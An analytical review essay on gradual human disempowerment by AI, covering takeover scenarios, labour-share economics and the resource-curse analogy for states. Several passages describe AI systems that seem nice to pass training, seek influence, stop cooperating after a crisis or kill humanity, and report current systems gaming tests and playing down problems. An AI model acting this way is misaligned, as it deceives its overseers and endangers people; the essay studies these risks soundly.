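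The first scenario begins with the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A campaign can use trial and error to find which messages persuade a voter called Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him work out whether electing her would bring about the kind of society he wants. Similarly, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. As AI gets better at hitting targets, the gap between a target and its purpose widens. Companies raise profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces make people feel safe by suppressing complaints. Investors own ever larger fortunes, but their advisers only make them believe that their money is having an effect.

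For a while people notice these problems and choose better targets. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, so AI has to make them too, again by pursuing something measurable. Many people have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, but society really is getting richer, and experts disagree in good faith about whether the situation is bad. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Human intentions become just one of many influences on the direction of society, and a weak one.

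In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training favours systems that perform well, and these would perform well because pleasing their trainers is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour might only reward systems that are good at seeming nice. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. They would make themselves useful for as long as that served them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause a few automated systems to fail, and the failures would spread. Once people could no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating. People could also lose control without a crash. For example, military leaders might issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

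A commenter on the post objected that this account misleads readers into imagining a takeover without robot armies. By that stage, the commenter argued, any effective army would be robotic, so the AI systems would control overwhelming military force even if they never used it. The objection applies to slow takeovers in general, since a takeover can be peaceful because nobody is in a position to fight.

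AI systems already show some of the behaviour that worries Christiano. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program or playing down problems in their work. Redwood Research calls this behaviour still somewhat incoherent. The behaviour supports the premise that training can teach a system to pursue the score instead of the task's purpose. It is weaker evidence for the second part of Christiano's account, because a system that cheats on a programming task does not necessarily seek influence over anything else.

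### Accumulating harms or one decisive event

The philosopher Toby Ord's understanding of existential catastrophe seems to rule out a gradual one. In a 2020 passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he describes it as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. She argues that a combination could be enough. In the accumulative catastrophes she describes, AI systems cause local disruptions, which spread through the connections between the economy, politics and the military and amplify one another, until society can no longer absorb a shock that it once could have.

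Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The global economy has split into one bloc led by the United States and another centred on China. Fabricated videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable markets. Riots follow, and distrust hinders every attempt to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into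 larger wars.

This scenario doesn't depend on a superintelligent machine, but the event that triggers the collapse is a weak point in it. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents might devastate a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the years of erosion.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that the effects are permanent. She also addresses the objection that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful, arguing that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should monitor and simulate how the harms interact.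 Until they do, governments can use the hypothesis to decide what to monitor, but not to judge how worried they should be.

Kasirzadeh's disagreement with Ord is mainly about the assumption that the cause of an existential catastrophe must be a single superintelligent system. She notes that Ord himself describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices, though he does not apply the idea to AI. He also calls an existential catastrophe the point where humanity failed, and a gradual process can have such a point. It would be the last moment when people could still have turned back, and it might pass without any visible event.

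### The argument in six claims

Scenarios like these depend on particular events, such as a cyberattack or a boom in management software. Kulveit and colleagues set out to make the case without them. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
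2. They do so because people have both explicit and implicit control over them.
3. If they come to depend less on people, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can worsen the loss in others.
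6. Therefore, if the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems at once, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Claims 1, 2 and 5 are empirical. The first is plausible as a rough average, though many people have lived under governments that gave them very little. The second is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has seen a society that does not depend on people. States funded by oil revenue come closest because they need little tax from their citizens, but they still need soldiers and officials. As for the fifth, links between the economy and the state can also limit a loss, as when a government regulates an industry. Which effect is stronger may vary by case.

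Claims 3 and 4 and the conclusion are conditional on a forecast that is not among the six claims. Kulveit and colleagues state elsewhere that they expect AI to offer a more competitive alternative to people in almost all roles, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship. The breadth of this forecast matters because if AI took over half of all work but could not do the other half, the people who did that half might gain leverage, since the rest of the work would depend on theirs.

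Even if AI did nearly all the work people do now, people would not necessarily be powerless. Claim 3 is that their influence would shrink, but the argument's conclusion requires it to almost disappear. Pensioners illustrate the difference. Most do no paid work, yet they own property, vote and often persuade governments to protect their pensions. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners rely on clerks, judges and police officers to uphold their rights, and that AI might take over those jobs as well. That is a fair reply, but it needs the further premise that the new enforcers would stop upholding people's rights. Someone could instead build an automated court that applied the law more faithfully than human judges do.

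Kulveit and colleagues offer reasons to expect the worse outcome. States and firms that give people less say might outcompete those that give them more, and owning assets might not protect people when the economy changes quickly. For the second point, they cite Beren Millidge's argument about the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, because a class can lose its dominance over a country and remain comfortable.

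In this argument, people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. Each system could follow its instructions faithfully while firms adopted it to save money and governments adopted it to keep up with rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. But if no AI resists, it is harder to explain why the loss would be permanent. Something else would have to stop people from taking back control, such as a rival who would gain if they relied less on AI, or a failure to agree on who should cut back first.

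### How the scenarios compare

The scenario in *AI 2027* (2025), which Alexander wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, unfolds much faster. A leading American company uses AI to automate AI research, and progress accelerates while the United States and China race each other. The story has two endings. In one, AI systems with goals of their own gain the trust of governments, build a robot economy and then kill humanity in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its systems, which leaves a small group of people with extraordinary power.

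| Scenario | What drives it | Does it need misaligned AI? | End state | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2004 | Competition among minds that can copy and divide themselves | No | Great wealth, possibly with no conscious beings | Open, perhaps long |
| Alexander, 2016 | Trade among automated firms | No | An economy that runs without people | Open |
| Christiano, part one | Pursuit of measurable targets | Yes, it pursues targets instead of their purposes | People no longer steer society | Open |
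| Christiano, part two | Training that favours influence-seeking systems | Yes | AI systems in control | Slow build-up, possibly a sudden end |
| Critch and Russell | Competition, then a closed loop of trade | Yes, in that firms' goals leave out human survival | Costly shutdown, war or extinction | A few years to automate most jobs, then open |
| Critch, 2024 | Automation, aided by people who accept replacement | No | Extinction | Control lost mostly in 2030–2040, last deaths by 2050 |
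| Kasirzadeh | Many harms that reinforce one another | No | Collapse with nobody in control | Late 2020s to 2040 |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions' shrinking need for people | No | Relative, then possibly absolute disempowerment | Open |
| *AI 2027* | Automated AI research and a race between states | Yes in one ending | Extinction, or rule by a small group | About five years |

Competition appears in nearly every row, and in several it would be enough to cause a loss of control without any misaligned AI. Because the scenarios share this cause, they are not independent pieces of evidence. If governments or firms found a reliable way to restrain competition, most of the scenarios would become much less likely.

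The fast and slow scenarios also differ less than their dates suggest. In the ending of *AI 2027* where humanity dies, people first hand over much of the economy voluntarily, as they do in the production web. Critch's gradual process could be over within fifteen years of the first AGI.

Scenarios with dates are easier to check. *AI 2027* made predictions for 2025, and when its authors checked them early the next year, they judged that measurable progress had been slower than in the scenario. Most of the gradual scenarios give no dates, so a year of slow progress is not evidence for or against them. Indicators could be used instead of dates. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much money AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital.

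## How people could lose economic influence

Kulveit and colleagues base the economic part of their argument on a loop in which wages give people spending power and their spending steers production. People who buy coffee every morning, for example, help keep cafés, roasters and farms in business. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Other rich countries are similar. According to the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, capital's share of income in the developed world has ranged from 20% to 40%, which leaves 60% to 80% for labour.

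People have economic influence as workers whom firms need and as consumers who decide which firms grow. If AI replaced most of their work, they would lose their influence as workers, and also their influence as consumers unless some other income replaced their wages. Consumption might still make up 70% of GDP, because a few very rich owners could spend more while everyone else spent less, so labour's share of income is a better warning sign.

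Competition is the main reason firms would replace workers with AI, but Kulveit and colleagues add two others. Employers have to follow minimum wage laws and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, while AI systems bring few comparable costs. People may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make worthless. If students avoid accountancy and firms stop training juniors, accountants become scarce, which gives firms more reason to use AI. This feedback loop can start before AI can do the job.

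### Why wages could rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how far automation could go before workers lose out. It divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet needs little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, even though people find it easy. As computing improves, a frontier moves up the ranking. Machines or people can do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

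In this model, wages depend on how scarce labour is compared with capital. In an economy with ten units of capital and one of labour, if machines can do half the tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much capital as each human task gets labour. If machines can do 80% of the tasks, the ratio falls to 2.5, because the capital is spread over more tasks and the workers are concentrated in fewer. At about 91% the ratio reaches one, and from that point on a worker earns no more than a machine that could do the same job.

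Korinek and Suh's equations give the following results for this economy if its capital stays fixed and the tasks are moderately complementary (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Output and total wages both start at 1.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
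| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In the model, wages more than quadruple and then lose nearly four fifths of their peak value, although output never falls. Wages rise while productivity gains outweigh the displacement of workers, and fall once they no longer do. If the tasks are more strongly complementary, wages rise for longer and then fall more steeply. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by roughly 85%. Workers would be doing better than ever shortly before the collapse, so rising wages would not show that they were safe.

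In reality capital grows, which makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, the outcome depends on how fast the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks. With the values they use in their simulations, wages keep growing in the long run if that share shrinks by less than 18% a year. If it shrinks faster, wages stagnate and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, the share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise almost as fast.

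The result changes if human abilities have an upper limit that machines can reach. Automation then becomes complete, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this over 20 years and over 5, the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for when human-level AI might arrive. In the 20-year version, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. Once it is complete, the economy grows by 18% a year. In the 5-year version, wages collapse after about three years. In another scenario, many tasks are automated quickly but some take much longer. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Because these scenarios differ, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that governments need policies they can adapt as events unfold.

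Limited natural resources make the outlook for workers worse. If resources in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, earn 10% of output, then even under business as usual wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Two changes help workers. If AI speeds up research, everything becomes more productive, including human work. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

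These simulations illustrate how the forces interact and are not forecasts. They leave out most of what matters for influence, because a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household still receives the rest of the income. In a real economy, the effect of a wage collapse depends on who owns the machines.

### Wages once AI can do all essential work

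*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes the economy after the transition to AI that can do any job, given enough computing power. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, is essential to growth. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He concludes that AI will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, and that some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

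Wages then cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that does the same work. If a computer that costs $20 an hour to run can do everything a bookkeeper does, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than $20 an hour. Human work becomes equivalent to a fixed amount of computing power, while the total amount of computing power keeps growing. When machines do as much work as all humans combined, labour's share of income can be at most half. When they do 9 times as much, it is at most 10%, and at 99 times it is at most 1%. Labour's share approaches zero as computing power grows, even though everyone may still have a job.

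Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI arrived. In his proof, he imagines some of them setting up a zone without AI and producing things as before. They would earn their old wages there, so a competitive market cannot leave workers as a whole with less. The proof fails if the zone also needs land or other scarce resources, because it would have to compete with AI-run firms for them. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

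This conclusion is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two models measure from different starting points. Workers at the peak of the table earn 4.7 because they work with plentiful capital that is of limited use without them. Once machines can do the work without them, their wage falls back to 1, which is what they earned with no machines. Restrepo's economy starts with labour as its only input, so his workers have no such advantage to lose. His result rules out wages falling below what people could produce unaided, but that level could still be far below present wages.

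People could lose economic influence even if wages stayed high. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, and this gives workers implicit control over firms. In an economy where AI did all the essential work, hardly anyone would notice if they stopped, so they would lose most of that control.

The transition to that economy could be smooth or uneven. If computing power is the main constraint, firms automate gradually, workers have time to move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but algorithms are the constraint, an occupation can lose much of its income as soon as a new method works, while workers whose tasks machines still cannot do earn a large premium. Workers would then gain and lose at different times, which could make it harder for them to act together.

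Restrepo's conclusion about labour's share depends on AI being able to do all essential work at a finite cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops this assumption and treats some physical bottleneck tasks as too expensive to automate. Labour's share then settles at a positive level instead of falling to zero. The influence people would keep depends on how many of them could do the remaining tasks.

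### Tasks that hold automation back

Economists call such tasks "weak links", because an economy, like a chain, is limited by its weakest part. Suppose a product takes ten steps of an hour each. A machine that does one step instantly cuts the time to nine hours and raises output by only 11%. Automating eight steps this way raises output fivefold, and automating a ninth doubles that, so most of the benefit comes from the last few steps. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. It argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

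*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates from US data that, within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The main benefit of automation has therefore been to move work from people to machines, whose productivity grows faster. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for around half of past growth.

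Forecasts based on weak links can be very cautious. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's work for output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable only after 2100. But Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has annual growth reaching 13% by 2040. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects annual growth of at least 30% by then, because Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to assume. The disagreement is largely about how soon the last few steps will be automated, and past growth gives limited guidance on that.

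If production still depends on tasks that AI can't do, known as weak links, the people who can do them have leverage. *Capital in the 22nd Century* notes that labour's share of income could rise, because these tasks become relatively expensive when AI makes everything else cheap. But this leverage lasts only until the tasks are automated, and not everyone can do them. In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns ever higher wages while automation reduces the value of most other workers' labour. Labour's share might then stay high even though most people had lost their bargaining power.

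### A smaller share of a larger economy

Labour's share of income could fall without wages falling, because output would be growing. Suppose output is 100 and labour's share is 60%, so total wages are 60. If output then rises to 300, after inflation, total wages fall only if labour's share drops below 20%.

- If the share falls to 25%, wages rise to 75. Workers are better off than before, but other income has grown from 40 to 225. This is a relative loss.
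- If the share falls to 10%, wages drop to 30 and other income rises to 270. Workers have lost half their pay while the economy tripled. This is an absolute loss.

The dividing line is 20%, where wages stay at 60. Half the old wage would be a disaster for many families, but it would not by itself be absolute disempowerment. Whether people were disempowered in that sense would depend on what else they owned or received, and on the price of land, energy and other necessities, which might rise even if AI made entertainment almost free.

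Taxes could reverse the absolute loss quite easily. A tax of about 11% on the 270 that goes to other income would raise the 30 needed to bring workers back to 60. The relative loss is much harder to reverse. To give workers 60% of the larger economy, a government would have to transfer 150 of the 270, or about 56%. A society could therefore protect everyone's living standards and still let workers' share of economic influence shrink by two thirds.

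### Living on capital or transfers

Many people expect to live off an AI economy by owning part of it. This would work best if ownership were widespread, but in the United States about 25% of people have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips or robots. The companies that gain most from AI may also stay private for longer, which would keep small investors out. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

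The essay estimates how unequal incomes would become if nearly all income came from capital. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has everything. US income before redistribution has a coefficient of 0.42. After full automation it might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machinery with underused labour.

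Beren Millidge makes a more radical objection in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. He argues that people would lose economic power even if they owned all the capital when rapid growth began, and gives five reasons.

1. New kinds of capital replace old ones. Factories eclipsed farmland, and computing power or AI systems could eclipse the assets that people own now.
2. Nobody can invest in the whole economy. An index fund tracks large established companies, while much of the growth comes from new ones that outsiders cannot easily buy into.
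3. Owners cannot capture all the value that others create with their capital, because they don't know exactly how much each user could afford to pay. AI agents could save what is left over and build up capital of their own.
4. Small leaks accumulate. If newcomers take a fixed part of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically.
5. Managers know more than shareholders and have more control over a firm's daily decisions. AI managers would widen that gap, so people could lose control while they still owned everything on paper.

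The fourth reason depends heavily on the size of the leak. At 1% a round, the original owners still hold half the economy after 69 rounds, while at 50% they hold less than 1% after seven. Millidge thinks incumbents now keep less than half of new value, but the rest has gone to other people, such as the industrialists who displaced the landed aristocracy. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to own property or control it in practice. One commenter on his essay pointed out that the law does not recognise AI property rights. Another argued that if AI managers were reliably loyal, owners would no longer know less than whoever runs their firms, because their own AI systems would keep them informed.

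The fifth reason is therefore the most convincing, since it requires no change in the law. Millidge expects most people to live much better during the transition and thinks their political power would outlast their economic power. He makes no firm prediction about whether humanity survives in the long term.

Transfers avoid the problem of unequal ownership. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, find that under plausible conditions governments could compensate the losers with taxes that do not discourage production, even if machines came to dominate human labour. A land tax is the usual example, since taxing land does not reduce its supply. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues for a steeply progressive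 global tax on capital. If only one country imposed it, investors could move their capital elsewhere.

All these schemes, like pensioners' rights, work only if someone keeps enforcing them, and people who live on transfers depend on the state for their income. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a more distant "Malthusian destiny", in which superhuman AI pushes people back towards subsistence. By then property rights might offer people little protection, because those who benefited from ignoring them would no longer need human workers, customers or soldiers.

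If the institutions held, life could be pleasant. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the best case as a more unequal and much richer Norway, with AI in place of oil. In that scenario, everyone would have a high standard of living, but people without much capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world. Norway's citizens can still vote on how to spend the oil money, so even in this comparison people would rely on politics to make up for lost economic influence.

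### How far the economy is from that point

History so far gives the argument little support. Automation may have produced half of past growth, yet labour's share of US output stayed near 60% for over a century. Displaced workers moved to other tasks, and investment kept labour scarce. This is good evidence that automation doesn't always erode workers' influence, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model also rise for a long time before they collapse.

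Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how far computers are from matching the combined capacity of human brains. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10²¹ operations a second, based on a source from 2023, and that of one human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. The computers were therefore equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, their capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times. That would take 33 to 46 years if it doubled every two years, as chip performance has under Moore's law, or 8 to 12 years if it doubled every six months, as the computing power behind leading AI systems did for about a decade. Even then, labour's share of income could be as high as half.

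The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A computer may need far less power than a brain for the same job, since a sum that takes a chip one operation may take the brain the equivalent of billions. But computers need robots to lay bricks or change a hospital bed, and nobody can build robots as fast as they can copy software. Andon Labs' AI agent Luna, for example, had to hire people to work in its shop.

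Data on jobs and AI use need careful reading. A survey that counts firms using AI does not separate those that draft emails with it from those that have handed their purchasing over to it. If employers hire fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, they may be replacing them with AI, expecting to do so later, or cutting back for unrelated reasons. This would hurt the people affected, but it could also happen in the early stage of the model, when workers move to other tasks and total wages rise. The argument that people could lose economic influence requires a much larger change, in which labour's share of output falls across the whole economy and keeps falling after workers have had time to move. For total wages to fall as well, that share has to shrink faster than output grows. If output tripled, for example, the share would have to fall from 60% to below 20%.

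## How people could lose influence over states and culture

Pensions, a universal income or a tax on computing power could support people who had lost their wages, but only while governments chose to keep these policies. Governments might do so out of decency or habit, but many scholars of the state argue that rulers have looked after their subjects partly because they needed things from them.

### Why rulers had to bargain

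In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly traced many of the rights of European citizens to rulers' need for money, food and recruits to fight wars. People hid these resources, bargained over them and sometimes rebelled, and taking everything by force would have required many more soldiers. So rulers made concessions, such as assemblies that could refuse a tax and courts that protected property, though few rulers set out to give anyone rights.

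The political scientist Margaret Levi explains in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why even a strong state has to keep bargaining. She assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get, but are limited by other people's bargaining power, the cost of collection and how far ahead they look. Taxes are cheapest to collect when compliance is what she calls quasi-voluntary, meaning that people pay because they think the government keeps its promises and their neighbours pay too, though they also know that evasion is punished.

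Suppose ten million people owe tax and the inspectors can pursue 100,000 cases a year. If 1% of people cheat, the inspectors can catch all of them. If 20% cheat, they can catch only one in twenty, and honest taxpayers begin to feel foolish for paying. The government therefore has good reason to keep its taxpayers' trust.

Some people doubt that this link matters much. The political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Harsh taxes there led to revolts, but not to pressure for democracy. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link is crucial even in the United States, and recalls Mitt Romney's remarks about "the 47%", the Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those Americans could still vote. Rights can evidently outlast the bargain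 that produced them, at least for people who live among taxpayers with the same rights.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

AI could weaken each of the state's needs that gave citizens bargaining power. Taxes are the simplest case. If most income went to the owners of computing power instead of workers, a government could raise most of its revenue from a few dozen companies. It would then have to keep those companies content, and it would lose little money by neglecting everyone else.

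Soldiers have mattered because states needed many of them and because they could refuse orders. Mass armies gave states a reason to keep their populations healthy, literate and reasonably loyal. In the Russian Revolution of February 1917, soldiers of the Petrograd garrison who had orders to fire on the crowds mutinied and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. A ruler with human soldiers and police can't be sure they will obey such an order, since some of them have relatives in the crowd. A ruler with armed drones would not have that worry, and would still need people to maintain, fuel and arm them, but far fewer. Engineers could also build automated forces that refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened conscript does, but whether those forces kept refusing would depend largely on who could change their software.

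Officials can delay an order, leak it or resign. The number of people working for a state also limits how closely it can watch the population. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 189,000 informants in a country of some 16 million, or roughly one person in sixty, but they could not read every letter or listen to every call. Software that transcribes and summarises conversations removes much of that limit and makes the state less dependent on officials who might become disillusioned with the government.

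Compliance changes for the same reason. If an AI system checks all ten million tax returns, 20% of people can no longer expect to get away with cheating, and a tax boycott is no longer much of a threat. Honest taxpayers also gain from this, and a democracy might use the same system to catch wealthy evaders and lower everyone else's taxes. Better enforcement therefore weakens citizens only if they have no other leverage over the government.

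These changes make rulers less dependent on the public, but they do not remove the rulers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the leaders of states and top AI companies are unlikely to lose power unless the AI is misaligned. It says the state's declining need for citizens could concentrate power in a few hands. If that is right, these changes would lead mainly to rule by a small group, and something else would have to happen for that group to lose control too.

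### What oil money does to governments

Oil-funded "rentier states" provide the closest test of these claims. They get much of their revenue from rents, meaning income from a resource that far exceeds the cost of producing it. Under the economist Hazem Beblawi's standard definition, foreigners pay the rents, the money goes directly to the state, and only a few people are involved in generating it. At times, oil has supplied more than half the revenue of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several of their neighbours. Scholars of these countries argue that there is "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution.

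Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea statistically with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored how democratic each state was from 0 to 10 and checked whether its oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the state's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A state as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have.

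The effect was larger in poor countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that finds an oil field worth $10 billion a year. If income per head is $800, the model predicts a loss of 0.93 points after five years, even after allowing for the extra income. At $8,000 the predicted loss is only 0.16, which fits the fact that oil did no visible harm to democracy in Norway or Britain.

Ross also looked for the causes. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes became more democratic, as the bargaining theory predicts, but this influence faded within two or three years. Adding taxes to his model shrank the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Adding government spending, which can buy support, reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending reduced it by 6%. Taxation, the most important mechanism for the comparison with AI, therefore explained a modest part of the effect,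 and his measures left most of it unexplained.

A more basic difficulty is that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to use "fixed effects", which essentially compare each country with itself over time. Ross disclosed in a footnote that when he did this, oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo focused on that difficulty in their reply, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled historical data, going back to the nineteenth century for some countries, to follow each country from before it relied on oil or minerals until long afterwards. They also estimated how each country would have developed politically without the resource, using resource-poor countries in the same region as a guide. They found that growing reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of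 their tests it was associated with slightly more democracy.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long time span obscures a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries while prices soared, and rulers received enough money to do without taxpayers for the first time. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after that. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* supports their finding with evidence from countries whose oil production fell. In the 15 years after production peaks, a country's democracy score rises on average by about nine percentage points relative to the average trend across the countries studied. Countries that peaked after 1980 account for most of the effect.

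Reviews of the literature still disagree. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil has a negative and robust effect on democracy. He also cites several newer studies that still find the effect when they include fixed effects, and reports that since 1960 no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become a democracy. Results for countries that are already democratic are mixed, with some studies finding that oil makes them more stable.

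Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical. They argue that the curse is overwhelmingly a feature of the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that historical accidents there have been mistaken for a global law. The sample includes only the small Gulf coast principalities that survived, and when Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find a curse. Latin America's oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find that oil has no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy.

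Oil money probably helps some autocrats stay in power, most clearly around the Gulf and in the period since governments took over the revenue. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares countries with an estimate of how they would have developed without the oil. It finds that democracy was 8% lower on average after the peak of discoveries, but that the effect depends on the quality of a country's institutions. This suggests that citizens will be in a better position if they already have independent courts, a free press and competitive elections when revenue from AI arrives than if they still have to win them.

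### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument from oil to AI. They claim that states, corporations and other large organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can affect whether those organisations stay in power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Once AI can do the work, they argue, educating workers will no longer bring that return, and governments and firms will put their money into data centres and power stations instead.

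According to Drago and Laine, this also undermines the hope that some jobs will survive because people prefer a human to do them. Most parents would rather have a human teach their children, but a state that expects no return from educated citizens has less reason to fund schools. A state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income might also fall behind rivals that let their companies reinvest the money.

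One suggested indicator is where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries' reliance on taxes from AI companies approached those levels, the resource curse would be taking hold. The indicator is useful because it could rise years before anyone lost a vote or a benefit, though Norway shows that a high figure does not determine how well people live.

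Autocracies with similar resource wealth can have very different outcomes for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and both were very poor when their long-serving rulers took over. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in deep poverty while the president's circle controlled the money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, argue that such differences arose because rulers built welfare states only when they faced a credible threat of revolt.

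Drago and Laine conclude that an autocrat with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might never face a credible threat, so he would have no reason to behave like the Sultan of Oman. They also expect AI to be worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to invest in other industries and the people who work in them. Another reason is that oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

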